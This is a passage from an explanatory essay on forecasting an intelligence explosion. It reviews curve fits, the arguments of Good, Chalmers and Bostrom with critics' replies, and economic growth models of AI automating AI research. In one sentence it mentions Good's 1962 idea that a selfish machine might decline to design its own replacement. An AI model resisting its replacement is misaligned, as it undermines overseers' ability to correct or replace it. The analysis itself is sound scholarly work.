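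Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat similar. An infinite time horizon might mean only that an AI system could do the kinds of task in the test with perfect reliability, however long they were. The system could still be bad at learning from few examples or at creative work, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power. A hyperbola fitted to time horizons could therefore correctly predict when they would become infinite, even if there were no intelligence explosion.

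### A singularity on a Tuesday

Cam Pedersen's tongue-in-cheek blog post *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, published in February 2026, shows how the choice of series and curve can produce a date. He collected five series:

- scores on MMLU, a widely used test of language models
- how much text a dollar buys from an AI model
- the time between major model releases
- the share of code written by the AI assistant Copilot
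- the number of papers about "emergent" AI behaviour on the preprint server arXiv

He chose a hyperbola because, unlike an exponential, it reaches infinity at a finite date. When he fitted all five series together, the best-fitting date was always the latest one his search allowed. A hyperbola that ends in the distant future is nearly a straight line over a few years, and a straight line fits noisy data well. He therefore kept only the series that fitted a hyperbola with an earlier end date better than one ending much later, which left just the count of papers.

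Pedersen's fit gave a Tuesday in 2034, to which he added a countdown in milliseconds. When he left the papers out of the fit, the date went back to the edge of the search range. A reader then pointed out that three of the test scores were wrong. Pedersen corrected them and reran the fit, but the date stayed exactly the same because those scores had never affected it.

Pedersen fitted a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, so any successful fit would have given a date. His choice to fit it to the number of papers determined which one. He acknowledges that nobody will publish infinitely many papers that day. He adds that the paper count, the only one of his series heading for infinity, measures human excitement about AI, while his measures of the machines themselves rise roughly linearly. Serious forecasters also have to choose a curve and a data series, though they use better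 data and more careful statistics. Hyperbolas fitted to population and economic output have given dates of 2026, 2030 and 2047.

### What the data can narrow

Data are more useful when a forecaster first states a model and then uses the data to estimate its parameters. If a process really is logistic, for example, the forecaster can calculate how uncertain an estimate of its ceiling is at each stage. *Forecasting* describes a study that used 35,000 fits to simulated S-curves to tabulate the uncertainty in each parameter, based on how much of the curve the data cover and the size of the measurement errors. Some forecasters still distrust any estimate of a ceiling made before the midpoint.

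Information from outside the series can help. Sandberg and colleagues simulated five noisy readings from the first half of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and repeated this 500 times. Their estimates of the ceiling averaged 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 when they already knew it. But knowing the growth rate also made the individual estimates more scattered, with a standard deviation of 0.19 instead of 0.14, so a single forecaster with one set of readings would have been hardly any better off. Direct knowledge of the ceiling helps more. For example, an epidemic can't infect more people than there are, and early case counts alone couldn't reveal that limit.

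The same approach works for runaway growth. In Li and colleagues' model, an observer who knows the initial rate and the size of each improvement can use the waiting times to estimate ε. A rough calculation for doubling-sized improvements gives a standard error of about 0.39 after four doublings, which is as large as the assumed value of ε. After nine doublings it falls to about 0.10. That would be good evidence that ε is above zero, but by then the singularity would be only weeks away on average.

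Waiting for more points on the capability curve is therefore a poor way to get an early answer. Studies of the research process could provide evidence sooner, for example by measuring how much progress speeds up when labour is added and how quickly ideas become harder to find. Ord also wants to know whether returns rise or fall as capability grows, and suggests requiring leading AI companies to report how long each round of improvement takes.

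## Arguments that start from the causes of acceleration

I. J. Good made the original argument for an intelligence explosion without using a growth curve. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

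### The step Good left out

Good's premises imply that each machine can design a better one, but not how much better. If people build the first ultraintelligent machine and it is a better designer than they are, it can design something better than itself, and its successor can do the same. But the machines can keep improving and still level off, just as the sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 keeps rising without reaching 2. Good assumes, without stating it, that each machine's gain is large enough to sustain the next gain, which an explosion requires.

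An earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), comes closer to a claim about size. Good thought the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, but one with the potential of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could then teach the machine how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. If the difference in cost between ordinary ability and genius is so small, returns near the human level are very high. Good had no evidence of this from machines, which at the time could play draughts and prove elementary theorems. He also thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling.

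Later defenders were more cautious. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) claimed only "a good chance" that vastly superhuman AI would follow human-level AI.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers restated the argument so that critics would have to say which premise they reject:

1. There will be AI, meaning a system at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
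3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

It follows that there will be AI++, or superintelligence. Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers lists disasters, resource shortages, disinclination and active prevention as defeaters, and thinks the last two are the most likely. Good had raised the possibility of disinclination in 1962, when he wrote that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. He suggested letting it improve itself instead.

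Chalmers classifies diminishing returns as a "structural obstacle", not a defeater. A defeater would stop machines from using a capacity they have, whereas diminishing returns would leave them without the capacity to build much better successors. His argument could therefore fail because of diminishing returns even with the qualification "absent defeaters".

Only the second premise rests mainly on an observed trend. To support the first, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. To support the second, he points out that new computer products soon become obsolete, and that programmers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm. Toby Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, objected that progress in learning algorithms had been neither especially rapid nor easy.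 Walsh is an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales who expects superhuman AI but doubts that it will lead to runaway growth in intelligence. Later evidence favours Chalmers, since Epoch AI's estimates show rapid gains in software efficiency. But human researchers made most of those improvements, so the gains provide little evidence about the third premise.

### The proportionality thesis

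The third premise depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its designers. The thesis implies that it can design a machine at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and that each successor can do the same. The thesis need not hold forever or for every kind of machine. If superintelligence means a hundredfold increase in intelligence, 49 generations of 10% increases are enough to reach it.

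The table compares this with two cases in which the gains shrink. Intelligence starts at 1 in each row.

| Gain in successive generations | Level after 10 generations | Level after 50 | Generations to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 2.6 | 117 | 49 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … | 1.33 | 1.56 | about 6 × 10^19 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, … | 1.21 | 1.21 | never |

In the last row, every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, but intelligence never rises more than 22% above its starting level. Walsh gives a similar example, in which each generation adds half as much as the one before and intelligence never more than doubles. In the middle row, intelligence grows without limit, but far too slowly to matter. The two lower rows begin with the same two gains, so someone who had seen only those gains could not tell the rows apart.

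The table gives the number of generations, but an explosion also requires each generation to be short. Chalmers argues that they would be short, because AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the brain.

Chalmers has little direct evidence for the thesis. He suggests that a 10% increase in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs worth much more than 10%. He gives the example of Alan Turing, who had a relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person but designed a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important.

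Thorstad (2024) replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is a single observation from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Sceptics can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall. He also argues that the example relies on confusing intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent but much worse at designing computers, and it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything at all.

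Walsh draws much the same distinction. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech and objects, but not any better at improving deep learning. People can also get better at a particular task much more easily than at learning in general.

Chalmers had already answered this complaint about the word "intelligence" by restating the argument without it. The restated argument applies to any ability that helps its possessor create systems with more of that ability, such as programming, provided that other important abilities improve along with it. The evidence then has to concern programming or AI research in particular. METR's findings about Anthropic's use of AI in its own research are such evidence, but they cover one company over a short period, so Thorstad's objection to the Turing example applies to them too.

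### Chalmers's reply to his commentators

In 2012 Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his paper. One commentator, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, objected that a series of increases would reach a limit if each was exponentially smaller than the last. Chalmers replied that his argument assumes a minimum gain for every generation, which rules out such a series. His reply is logically correct, but it leaves open whether real machines would achieve that gain. Chalmers accepted that the prospects for a full singularity might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and said he was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on it.

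He also described an analogy that a teacher gave him at a talk in Berkeley. A "superteacher" would teach better than any existing teacher. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The argument has the same form as Good's, but few people would accept its conclusion. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and that the limits of the brain may eventually shrink the gains. A defender of the intelligence explosion therefore has to show that AI design differs from teaching in these respects. One plausible difference is that AI developers can replace the hardware, while teachers have to work with the brains their pupils already have.

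Chalmers has another reply that does not require machines to keep getting smarter. Even if AI design soon reached its limits, machines could be much faster and more numerous than people. A being that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project would be far beyond us. Walsh objects that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. His objection applies to the claim that speed could produce human-level AI, but Chalmers is imagining faster geniuses. A more serious problem is that research also requires experiments, which faster thinking does not necessarily speed up.

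### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument a more quantitative form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to Thorstad, he expressed the speed of improvement as

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. If a machine does its own design work, optimisation power may rise in proportion to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. Bostrom obtained hyperbolic growth by assuming instead that recalcitrance falls as 1/I.

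In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. The same figures follow if human designers contribute a constant effort and the machine's contribution starts out equal to theirs, then grows in proportion to its intelligence. Every row of the table uses these assumptions, and intelligence again starts at 1. Recalcitrance also starts at the same value in every row, and the rows differ only in how it changes after that.

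| Recalcitrance | Time to double | Level after 12 months | After 18 months | After 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | 7.5 months | 3.8 | infinite | none |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 2.2 | 3 | 19 |
| Rises in proportion to I | 15.4 months | 1.8 | 2.1 | 4.3 |

Recalcitrance therefore determines the outcome. Although the argument seems to start from a cause, Bostrom estimated this most important premise from a growth trend. He supposed that a system's capacity had doubled every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law and advances in software, while design effort stayed about constant. Each doubling then takes the same effort but adds twice as many units as the one before, so the effort per unit must fall as 1/I.

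Thorstad rejects both parts of this premise. Transistor counts rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but he doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Research effort was not constant either, since doubling hardware capacity took about 18 times as much of it in 2014 as in 1971.

The second correction weakens Bostrom's argument less than it seems to. A doubling every two years multiplies transistor counts by about 3 million over those 43 years. The last doubling took 18 times as much effort as the first but added about 3 million times as many transistors, so the effort per transistor still fell more than 100,000-fold. If intelligence were proportional to transistor count, recalcitrance would have fallen nearly as fast as Bostrom assumed. If each doubling instead adds the same amount of intelligence, recalcitrance rose 18-fold.

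Thorstad's objection therefore depends mainly on his first correction, which concerns how intelligence relates to hardware. Bostrom's model makes optimisation power proportional to intelligence, so each unit of intelligence must add the same amount of design effort. We can't tell from a transistor count how much design effort the chips would supply if machines did the designing.

Bostrom also gave AI-specific reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Developers could train a system on far more text, run it on more hardware, or simplify an emulated brain so that it ran faster. Thorstad finds these improvements plausible but sees no reason to think they would continue long enough to produce superintelligence. Bostrom also suggested that a single software insight might be enough, or that a system might suddenly become able to apply general reasoning to its own design. Thorstad replies that Bostrom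 gives no evidence for either possibility, and that both do little more than restate the hypothesis.

### Harder ideas, bottlenecks and limits

Thorstad begins his own case against an explosion by placing the burden of proof on its defenders, because he considers sustained accelerating growth over several orders of magnitude an extraordinary claim. A thousandfold rise takes almost 350 years at 2% annual growth, and 20 years even with a doubling every two years. He argues that the defenders have given too little evidence to make an explosion credible, not that one is physically impossible.

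Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. People catch the easy fish first, so each later catch takes longer. Replacing human researchers with machines doesn't help, because the easy fish are still gone. But as ideas get harder to find, progress slows only if research effort doesn't grow fast enough to compensate. He accepts that machines may greatly increase research effort, and that some models of explosive growth already include falling research productivity. Falling productivity therefore makes an explosion harder but doesn't rule it out.

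Bottlenecks could stop acceleration even when most of the process improves quickly. If developers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Better hardware, for example, requires mines, factories and power stations as well as better designs. But this limit can rise. If machines take over all but 1% of the work, the maximum speedup goes from tenfold to a hundredfold.

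Physical limits must eventually end any growth. The best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Walsh adds that some limits may emerge from complexity rather than physics, such as the apparent limit of 100 to 250 stable relationships in human social groups. He sees no reason to think human intelligence is near its limit, but also little reason to think the limit is far above us.

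Chalmers replies that it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the maximum possible intelligence. Good gave a more specific reason in 1962. Human heads may be about as large as they can be without making us top-heavy, and neurons about as small as they can be without too much noise. Neither constraint applies to a computer that fills a building. He also considered that very large brains might be impossible to organise, as some businesses are, but he thought other explanations more acceptable. These arguments make it unlikely that intelligence has a ceiling just above the human level, but they don't show that machines could quickly get far beyond that level.

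Thorstad also argues that huge increases in computing power have brought only modest gains in performance. Exponentially more computing produced roughly linear improvement in chess and Go ratings, protein folding, weather prediction and models of oil reservoirs. The game ratings are weak evidence because the Elo scale is logarithmic, but that objection doesn't necessarily apply to weather prediction or protein folding.

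Defenders can avoid part of Thorstad's challenge by making a weaker claim. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. If that means five years, progress would be twenty times faster than before. This would count as a singularity in the broad sense, and it does not require machines thousands of times more intelligent than people. Bottlenecks are still a problem, because a twentyfold speed-up is possible only if no more than 5% of the work continues at its old pace.

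### The return on reinvested cognition

These disputes repeatedly concern what Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, calls the return on cognitive reinvestment. Developers can invest in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and use the thinking these provide to produce more of them. The return determines whether each round makes possible another of similar size or the gains die away.

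Yudkowsky treats this as a question for evidence, but the historical evidence is hard to interpret. For example, he thinks it is a mistake to compare the sizes of ancestral and modern brains to estimate how much intelligence extra brain tissue provides. He instead takes the growth of the brain in human evolution as evidence that additional tissue brought increasing benefits for survival and reproduction, presumably because the brain's wiring had improved. Larger brains have drawbacks, so natural selection would favour them only if the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. But even if he is right, the benefit was more surviving offspring, and none of these brains redesigned themselves. How much this implies about AI research depends on a further argument about how AI research resembles brain evolution.

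Yudkowsky proposed that people on each side write their assumed returns as formal curves and say which curves they think history rules out. A supporter of Good's argument would then have to specify how large the gains must be, and a sceptic how quickly they would shrink. Good, Chalmers and Bostrom identify a possible cause of acceleration, but none measures its return. Naming the cause is not enough to predict an explosion, because the same self-improvement loop could produce a hundredfold rise or stall almost at once.

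## Growth models of AI improving AI

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described the self-improvement loop with a growth model. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) credit him in *From AGI to ASI* with the first discussion of hyperbolic growth in AI that improves itself. His model is simple enough to work out by hand, and most later models relax one of its assumptions.

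### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* restates the model, which works like Chalmers's example of a finite-time singularity. AI programs take over the engineering that doubles computing speed, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes two years, infinitely many doublings take four years in total.

The sum holds only if each doubling takes the same amount of thinking as the one before. The programs must also do all the work, and thinking must be the only thing that takes time, so that a new chip factory is ready as soon as its design is finished. Money must never run short, and chips must have no physical limit.

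The table relaxes only the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of work.

| Work for each doubling, relative to the last | Length of successive doublings in years | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, … | 4 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8, … | 8 years |
| Twice as much | 2, 2, 2, 2, … | endless |
| Three times as much | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75, … | endless |

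If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, the extra speed exactly cancels the extra difficulty and growth stays exponential. Chips have been well below that threshold, on the explosive side. According to figures Thorstad cites, a doubling took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971, which is only about 14% more with each doubling. At that rate, Solomonoff's series would add up to 4.7 years instead of 4. The need for new equipment and factories with each generation of chips is a stronger reason to doubt his date than rising difficulty, because faster thinking can shorten that work only so far.

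### The idea production function

Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research by people:

A' = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of technology, A' is its rate of increase, L is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity. When β is zero, this is the equation for the two worlds that had the same history until machines took over the research.

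The exponent λ again accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and Jones kept it at or below 1. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace of progress takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). If β is 1, every doubling of technology halves its growth rate if the number of researchers stays the same.

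A fixed number of researchers therefore can't sustain even exponential growth. Jones attributed steady growth to the rising number of researchers. If that number grows at n per cent a year, technology's growth rate settles at (λ/β) × n per cent a year. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r.

This lets forecasters estimate r from history. If the number of researchers has grown by 10% a year and technology by 15%, r is 1.5. Both growth rates are needed, because the same 15% would imply an r of 0.5 if the number of researchers had grown by 30% a year. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that the conventional model of an intelligence explosion relies on this comparison, with the quality of algorithms as the technology.

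Now suppose AI systems do all the research, and let A be the efficiency of their software. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers, so L = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

A' = c × A^(1+ε), where ε = λ − β,

and a growth rate of c × A^ε. If r is below 1, ε is negative and growth slows as the software improves. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate, and A becomes infinite at a finite date. (Ord's paper uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + ε, which also has its threshold at 1.)

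In each row of the next table, β is 1.01 and software initially grows at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months. The rows differ only in λ.

| λ | r | After 12 months | After 16 months | After 24 months | After 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.69 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 12 | 78 |
| 1.01 | 1 | 6.3 | 12 | 40 | 10,300 |
| 1.40 | 1.39 | 26 | 4,100 | none | none |

The values in the last row come from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which averaged estimates for three areas of AI research. With a starting growth rate g of 0.154 a month, the earlier formula for the wait, 1/(ε × g), gives about 16.7 months. The formula holds because A^(−ε) starts at 1 and falls by a constant ε × g each month, and A becomes infinite when A^(−ε) reaches zero.

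That date illustrates the equation and is not a forecast. The calculation assumes a starting point at which AI systems do all the research, which no company has reported, and it leaves out every obstacle except duplicated effort and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The date also depends on how long the first doubling takes. In the last row it takes only 3.9 months, because growth is already speeding up. Li and colleagues show that if the first doubling actually takes 4.5 months, the model diverges after 19.0 months.

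Most of the acceleration comes late. Halfway to the predicted singularity, the growth rate has doubled, and it reaches ten times its starting value when 90% of the time has passed. Chan and colleagues calculated that if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, growth becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The ratio r determines whether the model diverges but not when. Halving both λ and β would leave r at 1.39 but lower ε to 0.195, and the model would diverge after 33 months instead of 17. The λ of 1.40 is also odd. It means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, whereas Jones had assumed researchers get in one another's way.

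### More researchers or better ones

When A measures efficiency, the model describes a growing number of researchers whose ability stays the same. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion and treats it as a rough lower bound, since the automated researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Chan and colleagues obtain the same equation for gains in ability, but only by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to those gains, which they call "potentially questionable".

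*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects to a model in which enough researchers can always make up for a lack of ability. Such a model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper separates capability from efficiency, which the variable A combines. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power yields on those tasks. With this distinction, more efficient software adds labour only on tasks that AI can already do.

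The objection can count for or against an explosion. If many mediocre researchers can't replace one outstanding researcher, an explosion driven purely by efficiency is less plausible. But for the same reason, a gain in researchers' ability might be worth far more than a proportional gain in their number. As Chan and colleagues note, this would make the true r higher than their equation implies.

### Generation time

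The equation A' = c × A^(1+ε) treats improvement as continuous, so a new idea speeds up research immediately. In practice, developers first have to build, train and deploy a system that uses the idea. Ord calls the time for one round of this process the generation time. It ranges from seconds for changes to the software tools around a model, to months for training a new model, to decades for a new way of making chips.

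If every round of AI improving AI takes the same time, a finite-time singularity is impossible however large the gains are, because any finite period contains a finite number of rounds and each adds a finite amount. Suppose a round takes three months and adds the square of the current capability level. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and, after a year and a half, about 10 trillion. Under the continuous version of the same rule, capability becomes infinite after three months, when the stepwise version has only doubled.

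Ord's theorem states exactly when a process made of such rounds diverges. It has to meet two conditions:

- the lengths of all the rounds, added up without end, come to a finite time
- the gains from all the rounds, added up without end, come to infinity.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. The roboticist Hans Moravec had come across the first condition when he generalised Solomonoff's model. Suppose that designing each generation of computers takes as much thinking as the first generation could do in two years. If the second generation is 4 times as fast as the first, the third 9 times and the fourth 16 times, and so on, infinitely many generations take about 3.3 years in total. If they are only 2, 3 and 4 times as fast, the first thousand generations take 15 years, and the total grows without limit.

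Dramatic growth and a finite-time singularity are different things. In one of Ord's examples, the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … units of time, and each round multiplies capability A by 2^A. Capability never becomes infinite in finite time, because the rounds shorten slightly too slowly. In another example, the rounds shorten only a little faster and capability rises by just 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. It does become infinite in finite time, but after a million rounds it has risen by only about 14, which is incomparably slower growth than in the first example.

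Generation times seem very unlikely to shrink all the way to zero. Ord concludes that once a model accounts for the length of the loop, the normal outcome is growth that is faster than exponential but has no finite-time singularity. In the continuous models, this outcome is a rare special case. It is consistent with a falling doubling time. In the series 1, 2, 6, 42, for example, the doubling time falls sharply even though every round takes three months. Charts of doubling times, including METR's, therefore can't show whether the loop is getting shorter.

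Li and colleagues add a delay to Jones's equation. The difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the best software that exists now, but the researchers run on the software that existed D months ago, because deployment takes that long. They prove that any fixed delay removes the singularity, whatever the value of r. Software that already exists determines the size of the research force for the next D months, so progress in that time must be finite, and the same holds for every later period of D months.

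Growth is still extremely fast if r is above 1. In the long run, the logarithm of A grows r-fold with every delay. For r = 1.39 and a delay of three months, about the length of a large training run, the logarithm doubles every 6.4 months. Software that had improved a thousandfold would reach a millionfold improvement about six months later, and a trillionfold six months after that. The proof assumes that every gain is subject to the delay, so it doesn't cover a system that can also improve instantaneously by another route. Ord doubts that the very short loops would get far without the long ones, since a model that keeps redesigning its own tools but never changes itself would probably soon run out of improvements to make.

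### Floors, ceilings and phases

If there is a limit on how short the rounds of improvement can get, capability does not become infinite in a finite time. Suppose each round raises capability by 20% and the first takes three months, so that capability initially doubles about every 11 months. If every round is 10% shorter than the last, the endless series takes 30 months, and capability is infinite at the end of it. But if no round can take less than a week, the rounds stop getting shorter in month 28, after 25 rounds, when capability is 95 times its starting level. Capability then doubles about every four weeks and reaches about 490 times its starting level in month 30.

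A curve with a finite-time singularity would fit this history perfectly for 28 months. It would then fail because rounds have a minimum length, which had not affected the earlier data.

Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through similar phases. It begins with exponential growth at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and growth becomes super-exponential. When generation times can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, capability nears a ceiling and growth slows, giving the whole curve an S shape.

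AI progress could hit a ceiling at very different levels. Even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments and can't predict a chaotic system far ahead. Long before that point, progress might run into the limits of silicon chips, neural networks, or the available training data, which contain little about skills that nobody writes down. An explosion might also stall early because of some weakness in the AI that started it. Jones's equation has no ceiling. However large β is, A keeps rising without limit, though more and more slowly, but this follows from the equation's form rather than from any finding about technology. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend the growth curve into an S well before any singularity, but they consider it unknown at what point this would happen in AI research.

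None of these limits rules out a singularity in the broad sense. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up of AI research could by itself create many of the dangers of an explosion.

### Linked sectors

AI research could improve more than software. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network of research sectors with two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes super-exponential if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

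A simple example with two sectors shows how the technological loop works. Suppose the automated research force is the efficiency of AI software multiplied by the power of the chips it runs on, and r is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips. Neither sector could sustain an explosion alone. But if the research force grows by 10% a year, software settles at 7% growth and chips at 5%. Together they enlarge the research force by about 12% a year, more than the original 10%, so growth accelerates. The condition for acceleration in this example is that the two values of r add up to more than 1.

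A little automation can matter if a sector has high returns. Suppose AI does only 5% of chip research, so that 10% more automated researchers add about 0.5% to that research. Thorstad's figures imply an r of about 5 for chips, so chips improve by 2.5%. Software then needs an r of only 0.75 instead of 1. The example ignores the years it takes to build factories, which would slow this loop considerably.

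Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation, with parameters chosen to match trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5% automation in the other sectors, it reached a finite-time singularity within six years. The six years don't include the time needed to fully automate software research. The figure also depends on trends recorded while people still did most of the research.

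The economic loop has a longer history in growth theory. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) shows that growth generally becomes explosive in standard models of research-driven growth once output can buy more labour. With a given technology, twice as many workers and machines produce about twice as much, but they also produce more ideas, so output eventually more than doubles. In Kremer's model of early societies, more output led to more births, and so to more people producing ideas. Scott Alexander suggested that AI systems could restore this loop.

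Trammell and Korinek surveyed this literature and found that machines able to produce more machines would dramatically raise economic growth even without automated research. Automating research would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it on its own. This fits the result for linked sectors, where the outcome also depends on how the loops combine.

### Tasks that resist automation

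Work that can't yet be accelerated limits how much the whole process can speed up, but the limit rises as machines take over more of that work. Davidson and colleagues model this effect and find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

Given their result, a sceptic has to show that a task AI can't do will stay out of reach while everything around it speeds up. But the result doesn't show that automation will be fast enough. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that we have no good data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they would hold back the rest.

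### When computing power runs short

Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for running AI systems. If a company's stock of chips stays fixed while its automated workforce grows, the effect on AI progress depends on how well labour can substitute for experiments.

Suppose each of a company's projects takes a day of thinking followed by a day of experiments. If the workforce becomes a hundred times larger and the thinking divides perfectly, the thinking takes about 15 minutes, but the experiments still take a day. The company then completes projects almost twice as fast as before, and adding more researchers can't make it more than twice as fast.

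Labour might replace some experiments, for example if careful analysis let researchers skip the less promising ones. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. The project above has an elasticity of 0.5. The table shows research output relative to its starting level, with computing power fixed and both inputs equally important at first.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | 1 million times the labour |
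|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 |

With an elasticity of 1, output rises with the square root of labour, which has the same effect as halving λ. In the earlier example, this lowers λ from 1.40 to 0.70 and r from 1.39 to 0.69, so the model, which diverged in under 17 months, now slows down from the start. With an elasticity below 1, fixed computing power eventually stops any acceleration, however high r was at first.

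Experiments may take a long time to become a bottleneck. If they take up half of a project's time at the start and AI speeds up only the rest, the project can go at most twice as fast. If they take up only 1%, the limit is a hundredfold speed-up. A low elasticity of substitution between research labor and experiments therefore implies that a ceiling exists, but not how high it is.

Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size. Whether this solves the problem depends on how large useful experiments have to be. If researchers must test ideas at a fixed fraction of the scale of their best models, the experiments grow as the models do, and the same chips can still run only the same number of them. But if small experiments are a good guide to what will work at large scale, the workforce can keep finding improvements with the chips it has. Chan and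 colleagues consider the evidence on this mixed.

### What the equations add and what they assume

Growth models can predict what would happen if an AI company moved half of its automated researchers to safety work, which a fitted curve can't do. With the parameter values that produce a singularity after 16.7 months, Li and colleagues' formula puts the new date at about 44 months. Diverting a constant share therefore only delays the singularity, but diverting a share that rises with capability can prevent it. For example, growth becomes exponential if the company diverts 47% of the workforce by the time software is ten times better and 85% by the time it is a thousand times better. The models make similar predictions for a freeze on new chips or a mandatory delay before deployment, and observers could later compare these predictions with what happened.

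The answers assume that the equation keeps its form and that λ and β stay constant in a range that nobody has observed. Researchers have tested the idea production function mostly on growth of a few per cent a year, while an intelligence explosion would involve growth hundreds of times faster. The usual estimate of r also assumes that research effort and technology have long grown at steady rates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the return to research outside such conditions and the role of research taste among the things economists still have to measure.

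The equation has to be extrapolated to a much larger workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can produce about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. A model uses roughly half a million tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. If AI reached expert level at today's running costs, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. If it now employs 2,000, that is a 10,000-fold increase, and the pace of progress would immediately rise about 400,000-fold with λ at 1.40, or a hundredfold with λ at 0.5. Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation leaves out this jump because it starts from today's pace.

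A jump of 400,000-fold is hard to believe, mainly because many steps in research have to wait for the result of the step before, so adding researchers doesn't speed up the work proportionally. Epoch AI argues that such limits on parallel work could delay a singularity. In the equation, they would appear as a λ that falls as the workforce grows, so a λ measured on thousands of human researchers could be far too high for millions of automated ones. A forecast that holds λ constant therefore still relies on extrapolation, though of λ rather than of the growth curve.

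## Measured returns to research and the automation seen so far

In the growth models, whether automated research speeds up or fades depends mainly on the returns to research effort, r, and on how easily labour can replace experiments. Economists have tried to estimate both, mostly with data from years when people did nearly all the research. AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI now does.

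### Research productivity in chips and the wider economy

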